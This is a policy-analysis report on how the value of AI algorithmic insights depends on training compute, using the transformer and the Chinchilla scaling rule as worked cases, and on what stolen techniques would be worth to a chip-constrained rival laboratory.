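# Compute-dependence of algorithmic progress, and whether stolen techniques help rivals with less compute

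## What could be stolen and how its worth is measured

Developers train a language model by feeding text to a large network of adjustable numbers and correcting the numbers step by step until the network predicts the text well. Training takes chips, data and a method. Over the past decade, methods have improved so much that developers can reach a given level of performance with far less computation, and researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress. Scale-invariant techniques save about the same share of computation in a small training run as in a large one. Scale-dependent techniques save a larger share as the run grows, and may save nothing in a small run.

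The United States restricts the export of advanced AI chips to China, and the leading American laboratories have largely stopped publishing their methods. A foreign laboratory short of chips therefore has a reason to steal those methods. The benefit would depend on which methods it stole and how much compute it could use to apply them.

### Weights, insights and outputs

A rival could take three things from a leading laboratory: model weights, algorithmic insights and model outputs. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a finished model, and anyone who copies them and has the chips to run them has a working system at once. Algorithmic insights are the know-how behind the model. A thief who takes them learns how to build a working system but doesn't get one. Any customer can collect model outputs, so a rival hardly needs to steal them. By training its own model on those outputs, which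 researchers call distillation, a rival can copy part of what the original model can do without learning how its developer made it.

The fullest treatment of the know-how is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. It defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance in efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. It sorts insights by the stage at which developers use them. Architectures, training algorithms, scaling laws and ways of cleaning data are used in the main training run or in preparing for it. Other methods are used after that run, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones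 they prefer. A last group makes a finished model cheaper to run or improves its answers. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public, so it covers a new way of filtering web pages but not the filtered pages.

Insights are hard to keep secret for some of the same reasons that they are useful. Many are short enough to memorise and pass on in a few sentences. Many people have to know them, because engineers need to see a technique to apply it, and they get recorded in code, design documents and slides. Outsiders can sometimes infer an insight from the product, as they could with the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how much an insight is worth and how easily a laboratory can guard it. Experts at their workshop thought that the core idea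 of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Other insights are too long to memorise, such as a custom training pipeline, which may run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

Unlike a stolen file, a better training method improves every model the thief trains afterwards, which RAND calls a generative advantage. A rival that learned RLHF before its inventors published it would not have gained a model, but it could have made each of its later models markedly more usable. RAND adds that a stolen recipe is valuable only to an actor with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. An actor without them might still sell the recipe or use it to close one particular gap.

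### Aschenbrenner's claim and the reply

How much that condition matters is disputed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, that the breakthroughs then in progress would matter more within a few years than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He therefore thought leaks mattered much more than export controls on chips, which he estimated raised Chinese laboratories' compute costs perhaps threefold. He based his estimate of the breakthroughs' value on a trend of compute efficiency improving roughly threefold a year. At that pace, a two-year lead in methods is worth ten times the compute, and a four-year lead is worth a hundred times.

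Aschenbrenner also argued that the supply of training text would run out, and that a bigger cluster using the old methods would then produce no better model. Only laboratories that knew the next methods would keep making progress. If he is right, the worth of those methods can't be expressed as a compute multiplier, because no number of chips would make up for not having them.

Researchers objected in 2025 that a multiplier measured at the frontier may not hold for a laboratory with far less compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared old and new designs at a range of sizes and attributed most of the historical gain to changes that help mainly at large scale. If so, a laboratory with little compute would get much less than tenfold or a hundredfold from the same secrets. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking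 LLM Advancement*, also distinguish compute-dependent from compute-independent techniques, but they stress the second kind. They argue that enough techniques work at every size that hardware restrictions can slow a laboratory without stopping its progress.

### Compute, loss and compute-equivalent gain

Comparing these positions requires common units for compute and performance. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into a model, and researchers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers usually measure performance in pretraining, the main phase of training, by pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of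 text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its loss on that word is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. If the probability is one in five, the loss is about 1.6.

Loss falls with scale in a regular way, and a formula fitted to the fall is a scaling law. A widely used form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of adjustable numbers in the model, D the amount of training text, and E the error that would remain however large both became. Researchers fit the other constants to data. The exponents α and β set how fast the error shrinks as the model and the dataset grow. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the formula links a compute budget to the loss that a developer can expect from it.

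Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) to compare improvements that developers make after training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. The CEG measures how much extra training compute would have raised performance by the same amount. For a training method, it is the compute that the old method needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute that the new method needs. If the old method takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the new one takes 2 × 10²⁴, the CEG is 3.

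A single number is enough only if the ratio is the same at every size, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the CEG as a function of compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, shows the difference on a graph of capability against training compute. A constant gain shifts the line sideways, while a gain that grows with compute makes it steeper.

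In this example, a leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP, a rival trains with 10²⁵, and only the leader has the two hypothetical techniques at first. Each side's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the CEG of the methods it uses. The last two columns show the leader's effective compute divided by the rival's.

| Technique | CEG in the rival's run | CEG in the leader's run | Leader's advantage before the theft | Leader's advantage after the theft |
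|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gain | 3 | 3 | 30 times | 10 times |
| Growing gain | 2 | 6 | 60 times | 30 times |

With the constant gain, theft returns the rival to the tenfold disadvantage it has in chips. With the growing gain, theft doubles the rival's effective compute but still leaves it 30 times behind. The second technique is worth more than the first to its owner but less to a thief. In both rows, theft multiplies the rival's effective compute by the CEG at the rival's own size, regardless of the leader's CEG, which may be much larger.

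### The estimate of 22,000 times

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate of how far methods have improved, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. Working mainly from published results, they gathered models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on three standard collections of text. For about 231 of these, they had the loss, the publication date, the size of the model and the size of its training dataset. They then added publication date to the scaling law, so that a newer model is treated like an older one that is larger and has seen more text. They assumed that effective size and effective data each grow at a constant rate, and estimated the two rates by fitting the formula to the models. Because compute is proportional to size times data, the sum of these rates is the growth rate of effective compute.

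Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the formula and chose one that predicted held-out models well. It implies that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gives 7.8 months. At that pace, the compute needed would halve about fourteen times from 2014 to 2023, which gives the figure of roughly 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues quote this figure for 2012 to 2023, the span of the dataset, but the extrapolation starts in 2014, the date of the earliest model whose training compute was known. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same years, so even on this estimate chips contributed more than methods.

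Ho and colleagues call the 22,000 a naive extrapolation, and because gains compound, it is very sensitive to the halving time. Over nine years, halving every 4.5 months would give a factor of about 17 million, while halving every 14.3 months would give about 190. They did not observe a gain of even 10,000 in their data. They also warned in 2024 that the extrapolation neglects scale-dependence, since recent innovations might bring little or no benefit in much smaller models. They had tested versions of the formula in which the scaling exponents differ or change over time, as they might if gains grew with scale. These fitted almost as well as the version they chose, so the dataset gives only weak grounds for preferring steady gains to gains that grow with scale.

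A forum post from February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, illustrates how easily an analyst could mistake larger training runs for better algorithms. Suppose that the switch to the transformer was worth ten times as much at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018, and that developers made the switch in 2018 and afterwards changed only the size of their runs. An analyst using the method of Ho and colleagues would still report a further tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years.

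RAND bases its account of what insights are worth on the same paper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues begin their summary with the eight-month halving, restate it as a roughly threefold gain each year, and argue that theft could save an adversary years of work. They say they do not try to quantify the impact of any particular theft. That caution is needed because threefold a year is an average over models that differ in training compute by more than eight orders of magnitude. Epoch AI, where most of the team behind the 2024 paper worked, warns against naively applying the results to models trained on small compute budgets, which are the kind a rival short of chips would train.

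### Whitfill's objection

The yearly rate may itself be wrong. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that Ho and colleagues treat all laboratories in a given year as having equally good methods. Some plainly have better ones, and a laboratory decides how much data and compute to use after it has seen how good its methods are. If laboratories with strong methods use less data because they can lead the market with a modest training run, large datasets will tend to go with weak methods. Extra data will then look less useful than it is, and the estimate of progress will be too high because it includes improvement that came from data. If the best laboratories instead use the most data, the estimate will be too low.

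For a rough estimate of the error, Whitfill simplifies the formula to its data term and compares two values of the exponent β. Experiments that hold the method fixed give a β of about 0.37, so doubling the data cuts the term by about 23 per cent. The fit by Ho and colleagues gives about 0.04, so doubling the data cuts it by less than 3 per cent. Their formula for the rate of progress divides by β, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate about nine times too fast.

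The factor of nine applies to the yearly rate, before compounding, so the total gain from 2014 to 2023 would fall from 22,000-fold to about threefold, not to about 2,400-fold. Methods would then halve the compute requirement every six years or so. So small a gain is hard to believe, because Ho and colleagues cite a comparison in which a transformer from 2017 matched a translation model from 2014 with 61 times less compute. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure "very much a first-pass argument" and allows that the exponents may differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their dataset. The simulations in the note are better evidence that the problem is real than of its size or direction. With true progress set at 45 per cent a year, a correlation of −0.5 between data and quality of method produced an estimate of 93 per cent, and +0.5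 produced 16.5 per cent.

Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 paper, wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026 that this objection was potentially devastating and that scale-dependence probably explains part of the measured gain. Ho's best guess is nonetheless higher than before, at around tenfold a year with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, because it counts the training that follows pretraining. Ho also attributes a large share of the progress to better data. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. A rival that stole one year's progress would raise its effective compute by about 12 per cent if Whitfill's correction held in full, nearly threefold on the 2024 estimate, and around tenfold on Ho's current guess.

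### Two questions for each technique

Even an exact yearly rate of algorithmic progress would not be enough to determine what a theft is worth, because it averages over techniques that behave differently at different sizes. It is more useful to consider each technique or model separately and ask two questions about it.

A technique's value at the rival's own scale is its CEG in a run of the size that the rival can afford. This gain determines what the rival can build that it previously could not. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, in which more actors can afford a given level of performance as efficiency improves. This is the measure that matters to anyone worried about a particular dangerous capability, such as automated cyberattacks. A gain of two or three may be enough for a rival to reach that capability, however far ahead the leader remains.

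A stolen technique's worth also depends on whether it helps the rival more than the leader, since that determines their relative position. Pilz and colleagues pair the access effect with a performance effect, by which the same improvement raises what the best-funded developer can do, so that it tends to stay in front. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of a tenfold gap in compute, which stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally from a trick. Stealing a scale-invariant technique can therefore cancel the leader's advantage in methods, but not its advantage in chips. To reduce that advantage too, a technique has to work better in small runs than in large ones. For example, a technique worth a factor of 4 to the rival and 2 to the leader would reduce a tenfold gap to fivefold.

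## The transformer, whose advantage grows with training compute

The transformer is the best-documented case of a scale-dependent technique, because researchers have compared it with the design it replaced in training runs of several sizes. Google researchers published it in 2017, so rivals didn't need to steal it, but the comparison still shows how much stealing it would have helped laboratories with different amounts of compute if it had been secret.

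### How the two designs read text

The older design is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and carries forward a memory, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. At each token, components called gates set how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much of the memory to use in the next prediction. If a name from 500 tokens earlier would help with a prediction, the network can use it only if the memory still contains some trace of the name after 500 updates.

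This design also limits how much work chips can do at once. As the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the network's state after each token depends on its state after the previous one, so training time grows with the length of the passage. Chips can process many passages side by side, but within each passage they must process the tokens in order.

A transformer uses an operation called attention instead of a running memory. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones and draws information directly from the relevant ones, however far back they are. Because tokens don't have to be processed in order, chips can process a whole passage at once during training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) reported a new record for translation quality with a model that took as little as twelve hours to train on eight chips. However, the number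 of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length.

A gain measured in FLOP reflects better prediction but not the benefit of parallel processing, which saves time rather than arithmetic. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers trained on the same text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where there was more preceding text to use. Among the transformers, larger models improved faster as they read further into a passage. This suggests one reason the transformer's advantage would grow with scale.

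### Gains from 8 to 352 times

Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of small models on C4, a public collection of web text. The LSTMs had a single layer and largely followed a strong recipe from 2017. The "modern" transformers used design choices that are now standard, and the "retro" transformers reversed four of them to come close to the original design. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than today's leading models. The final experiments took three days on eight chips.

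The team searched for the best learning rate for each family, which sets how strongly each correction changes the network. They then took the lowest loss that the family reached at each level of compute above 10¹⁶ FLOP, subtracted 1.9 for E, the floor in the scaling law, and fitted a power law to the remainder, called the reducible loss. Ten times more compute cuts the reducible loss by about 14 per cent for the LSTM and 19 per cent for the modern transformer. The retro transformer improves almost as fast as the modern one, so nearly all of the faster improvement came with the switch from the LSTM to the transformer.

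The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, which takes the transformer about 10¹⁵ FLOP. (The ratio is 5.9 when calculated from individual training runs instead of fitted curves.) The ratio rose to 29 within two more orders of magnitude of compute. By extrapolation, it was about 77 at the scale at which the transformer was introduced in 2017.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. At that size, they estimate that switching from LSTM to transformer gave a gain of 352 times. They attribute a further factor of 3.7 to the Chinchilla rule, which later corrected the balance between model size and data, and a factor of 2.6 to scale-invariant changes. Multiplied together, these factors give a gain of about 3,360 times, or roughly a doubling every year since 2012. Measured by logarithms,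 which turn multiplied factors into shares of a sum, the two scale-dependent changes (the transformer and the Chinchilla rule) account for 88 per cent of the gain, and the transformer alone for 72 per cent. Earlier versions of the paper gave higher figures, and the abstract listed for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, still gives a total of 6,930.

The total of 3,360 is about a sixth of the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues extrapolated, and it applies to a rather modest training run. Epoch AI points out that the run's compute budget comes from the trend across all notable models, which is well below the largest ones, and that GPT-4 used at least 700 times as much compute. For much smaller runs, of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues get a total of only 76 by combining their 7.9 with published estimates for other improvements, including better data.

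### Why the gain grows

The growth follows from the two fitted curves. Suppose that the old method's reducible loss is aC^−α and the new method's is bC^−β, where C is training compute. (These exponents describe the effect of compute, unlike the α and β in the earlier scaling law, which describe model size and data.) If f is the compute-equivalent gain, the new method needs only C/f to match the old one:

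aC^−α = b(C/f)^−β

Rearranging gives (C/f)^β = (b/a)C^α, and therefore

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every level of compute. If β is larger than α, the gain keeps rising with compute, even if nobody improves either method further.

The fits by Gundlach and colleagues give a = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and b = 86.2 and β = 0.093 for the modern transformer. An LSTM trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP has a reducible loss of about 2.47. The transformer reaches the same loss with about 3.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a gain of about 26-fold. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by 1.9.

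A thief would instead want to know the gain from using a fixed compute budget on the new method. Here C is the transformer's compute, and the same algebra gives a gain of (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1). This version grows faster, by a factor of 2.4 for each tenfold increase in compute, and the published figures of 77 and 352 come from it. The table applies both versions to the same two curves.

| Compute (FLOP) | Gain if the LSTM uses this compute | Gain if the transformer uses this compute |
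|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 | 15 |
| 10¹⁸ | 26 | 91 |
| 10²⁰ | 94 | 540 |
| 10²² | 340 | 3,200 |

The lower rows are extrapolations far beyond the experiment. The last figure is much larger than 352 because it compares the LSTM with a modern transformer trained on a well-chosen amount of data, so it includes the Chinchilla correction and later refinements.

If the transformer had stayed secret, and its owner trained with 10²² FLOP while a rival trained LSTMs with 10²¹, stealing the design would have multiplied the rival's effective compute by about 1,300 on these curves. That is well under half of the owner's gain, but it is still large because the rival's training compute is far above the level at which the transformer's advantage begins.

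How far ahead the owner would remain after the theft depends on the unit. The owner would be ten times ahead in transformer compute, which is the difference in chips. The gap between the same two models would be about 24 times if measured in the compute an LSTM would need to match them, but neither side would still be using LSTMs.

### Progress against an old baseline and a new one

Estimates of yearly progress also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers trained with more compute each year. All use a mixture of experts (MoE), so each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The gain from these models' methods grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs. But it is always twofold when measured against dense transformers, in which every token passes through the whole network, so estimated progress is zero.

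With the exponents above, larger budgets alone produce the growth measured against LSTMs if compute rises about 3.5-fold a year. A rate measured this way is therefore a poor guide to how much a rival that already uses transformers would gain by stealing the latest year's methods.

The figure of zero assumes that MoE is worth a factor of two at every size, which may be wrong. A commenter on *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum post about the paper, cited experiments from January 2025 in which MoE gave a threefold gain with an eighth of the model active and a sixfold gain with a thirty-second active. Those gains required three and six times as much training text per active parameter, so comparisons that give both designs the same amount of text would miss part of them. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought,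 cites two further papers with estimates of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and 20 times at 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, but in both papers the gain over dense models grows with compute. If that is right, there was progress over dense transformers too, and some of it depended on scale.

Using the earlier, higher figures, Forethought also estimates that efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have improved 155-fold if every training run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Almost all of the progress at constant compute comes from the switch to the transformer, so without it the doubling time would be far longer.

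A developer confined to 10¹⁸ FLOP would therefore have received about half of the progress, measured in doublings of compute efficiency. That budget is at least ten million times smaller than GPT-4's, yet even at that scale the new methods improved efficiency by two orders of magnitude. These figures support the argument by Gundlach and colleagues that large developers gained more, but not the stronger claim that a small developer gains little from the methods.

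### How far the extrapolation holds

The figures for large runs depend heavily on the exponents, because the extrapolation compounds any error in them. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by shrinking and widening the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25 per cent. When they held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. When they held the coefficients fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times, though that test is less informative because it also changes the losses within the measured range. In every version, the two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that the advantage grows with compute than of its size in 2023.

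Epoch AI describes the method as "heroically extrapolating", since the LSTM runs in the earlier version stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the conclusions reached 10²³. It adds that the scale-dependence could itself depend on scale, so the transformer's advantage over the LSTM may grow across the measured range and stop growing beyond it.

Speech models show the same pattern as text models, but the effect is smaller. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers at Amazon to predict the next moments of recorded speech, using up to 23,000 hours of voice commands. The scaling exponents were 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer. At these exponents, ten times more compute multiplies the transformer's gain by about 1.5, compared with 2.4 for text. The LSTM was better at small sizes, so a developer limited to those sizes would have done worse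 by switching to the transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues cite some contrary evidence from Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found that translation models combining LSTM and transformer parts improved with extra data at much the same rate as pure transformers. This weakens the case only a little, because the result concerns data rather than total compute and doesn't cover a pure LSTM.

More recent work has found changes of slope at somewhat larger scales. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that adding one operation, without changing the model's size or FLOP, gave a gain of 1.12 times at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.25 times at 10²⁰. The researchers suspect that the operation helps more in deeper networks, and the best networks get deeper as compute grows. Over the same range, the LSTM and transformer curves imply that the transformer's gain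 over the LSTM rises sixfold. Both gains grow with compute, but only the transformer's grows enough to matter much to a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips.

### Whether the LSTM had a fair test

A badly tuned LSTM would exaggerate the transformer's advantage, and if the tuning got worse as models got larger, it would also exaggerate how much that advantage grows. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, and they acknowledge that a wider search for good settings at every size could improve the LSTM's slope. However, they tuned the LSTM's learning rate separately, tried a two-layer version, which did worse at every size, and removed a standard safeguard against memorisation because the LSTM did better without it.

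One setting may still have held the LSTM back. The training passages were 128 tokens long, but the corrections to the LSTM reached back only 32 tokens, a limit the transformer didn't have, so the LSTM had little chance to learn connections over longer distances. But 128 tokens is short for a transformer, whose advantage in the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues lay in the later tokens of much longer passages. These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is larger.

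A redesigned LSTM poses a more serious challenge. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared standard dense transformers with xLSTM, a recurrent network that chips can train in parallel. Across 672 training runs using 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, the xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer for the same compute. Its memory updates take less compute than attention, which leaves more for a larger model. Several of the researchers work for NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM, but their models had up to 7 billion parameters, over 200 times as many as the largest that Gundlach and colleagues trained.

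The factor of 352 therefore applies to the LSTM of the 2010s, not to recurrent networks in general. A laboratory that never learned of the transformer might eventually have closed much of the gap by improving its recurrent networks, in which case keeping the transformer secret would have given its developer a lead of some years. It is hard to say how many, because xLSTM came long after 2017 and borrows part of the transformer's layout.

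### What the FLOP count leaves out

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data and took a gain of about three times from other research. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and scored the results on a set of fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a gain of 12.0 times and better recipes a gain of 3.7 times. All the recipes were for transformers, so the experiment begins after the switch from LSTMs and doesn't contradict its importance. It does show that much of the later progress appeared in small runs, so recent secrets look more useful to a rival short of chips than the history of the transformer would suggest.

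The totals also exclude reinforcement learning, which produced much of the recent progress in reasoning. Forethought expects the gains from reinforcement learning to grow with scale too, because a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reinforce its successes, but it finds no conclusive evidence of this.

FLOP counts also leave out the benefit of the transformer's parallel training, so they understate its value. A laboratory with older or fewer chips still has to finish a training run in a reasonable time. If LSTMs leave its chips partly idle, switching to transformers helps more in practice than the FLOP count implies, and small laboratories benefit as well as large ones.

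### Techniques that look weak in small tests

A gain that grows with compute may be hard to notice in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limited compute can therefore keep a lab from discovering a method as well as from benefiting from it. If so, theft has a benefit that the compute-equivalent gain doesn't include, because the rival learns which of many unremarkable ideas deserves a full-sized run. Conversely, many changes look good in small runs and disappoint in large ones, according to Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and is quoted by Epoch AI. A list of ideas that the leader tried and rejected could therefore save a rival a lot of compute.

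Fairly little compute was enough to reveal the transformer's advantage in translation, which was clear from a model that took twelve hours to train. In the speech experiments, however, a laboratory that tested only the smallest models would have kept the LSTM.

Forethought argues that secrets of this kind become harder to keep as training runs grow. It suggests that with 2026 budgets, even a badly built transformer might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one, so anyone who tried the idea would notice the advantage. If so, secrecy mainly holds back laboratories that can't run large experiments.

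## The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so doubling the number of parameters (N) within that budget means halving the number of tokens (D). In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a better rule for dividing the budget than the one developers had followed since 2020. The new rule was to increase model size and training data in equal proportion as compute grows. It is so short that, if DeepMind had kept it secret, an employee could have revealed it in a single remark.

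### The two rules

The older rule came from Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI. They noticed that large models learn more from each token than small ones do, and concluded that a developer should train a very large model and stop long before it has learned all it can from its data. They estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, where C is training compute. A developer with ten times more compute would therefore make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times more data.

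Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) introduced the newer rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division in three ways. In one, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found which size reached the lowest loss. Across the three methods, the best model size grew as compute raised to a power of 0.46 to 0.50, so a developer with ten times the compute should use roughly three times as many parameters and three times as much text. This works out to about 20 tokens per parameter at any budget.

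DeepMind tested the rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0 per cent. The team also changed the optimiser (the procedure that corrects the parameters) and the mix of text, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the rule. This was also their only comparison at that scale.

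OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. For GPT-3's compute, the best model size is therefore the square root of 3.15 × 10²³ / 120, or about 51 billion parameters, and the best amount of text is about 1 trillion tokens. That model would have been less than a third of GPT-3's size and trained on more than three times as much text.

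### Why the 2020 estimate was wrong

Kaplan and colleagues drew their conclusions from small models, most of them far smaller than GPT-3, and two features of their method distorted the results at that size.

Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn each entry in the model's vocabulary into a list of numbers. These are a negligible share of the total in a large model, but they make up half in a model with about 10 million other parameters. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) used the Chinchilla scaling law to simulate models of the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used, leaving out the embedding parameters. They got an exponent for model size of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020. Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when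 they left out the embeddings.

The other problem was the warm-up, the opening phase of training in which the developer gradually raises the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, so small models had to train on more text than was efficient just to complete it. This made small models seem to need more data than they did, so the best amount of data appeared to grow slowly with compute.

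*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) corrected the errors one at a time across more than 900 training runs. It first reproduced the older result, with an exponent of about 0.84 on one of its two datasets, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before an adjustment brought it to 0.73. Counting the computation in the model's last layer, which the older study had also left out, reduced the exponent to 0.71, and shortening the warm-up for small models reduced it to 0.60. Tuning the optimiser separately for each model size brought it to 0.50, the Chinchilla value. Both 2024 studies found that the schedule for lowering the learning rate later in training, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed for the discrepancy, made little difference.

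### The saving at three budgets and at GPT-3's

A fitted scaling law makes it possible to calculate how much compute the better rule saves. The original Chinchilla fit is unreliable for this purpose. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph and found that the DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped too early. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team trained Chinchilla with 20. The corrected formula, which agrees with the figure of 20, is

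L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The second term is the error due to limited model size, and the third is the error due to limited data. If a developer divides the budget optimally, the two terms sum to about 1,968 × (C/6)^−0.178. Under the Kaplan rule, model size is 1.3 billion × (C / (8.64 × 10¹⁹))^0.73, and the number of tokens follows from the budget and the model size.

With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, for example, the Kaplan rule gives 51 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens. The size term is 0.09 and the data term is 0.27, so nearly all the avoidable error comes from too little text. A developer using the best division would need only 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, 2.4 times less, to reach the same total of 0.36. The table shows the same calculation for other compute budgets, along with the reductions in compute given by Gundlach and colleagues' formula, which uses rounded versions of the original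 constants.

| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan rule: parameters, tokens | Best division: parameters, tokens | Saving, corrected constants | Saving, original constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion, 12 billion | 0.9 billion, 20 billion | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 51 billion, 43 billion | 10 billion, 210 billion | 2.4 times | 3.7 times |
| 3.15 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 520 billion, 100 billion | 53 billion, 990 billion | 5.5 times | 11 times |
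| 10²⁵ | 6.5 trillion, 260 billion | 310 billion, 5.3 trillion | 17 times | 46 times |

The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules coincide at about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Above that, the compute saved by following the Chinchilla rule grows without limit, because the Kaplan rule increases the amount of training text so slowly that the data term eventually accounts for almost all the error. At very large budgets, the saving grows by a factor of about 2.8 for each tenfold increase in compute.

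Gundlach and colleagues include the 3.7-fold gain in their total of 3,360 times for 2023. They add that this gain stays below ten times across much of the range of compute in use. In their formula, the gain passes ten times at around 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than GPT-3 used, so the statement holds for most models but not the largest. With the corrected constants, the gain passes ten times at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

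The last two rows are the least certain. They involve training on less than one token per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues excluded the five most extreme such runs because their losses were much higher than the formula predicted. The true penalty for following the Kaplan rule at these sizes could therefore be larger.

But real developers didn't follow the Kaplan rule that far. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on three times as much text as the rule recommends and made the model a third of the recommended size. On the corrected formula, the best division would have reduced the compute OpenAI needed by a factor of only 1.6. The same calculation gives 2.0 for Gopher and 2.9 for Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. Ho and colleagues likewise estimate a saving of two to four times for the largest models. These lower figures are a better guide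 to what the discovery was worth in 2022 than the savings in the table.

### What a thief would have gained

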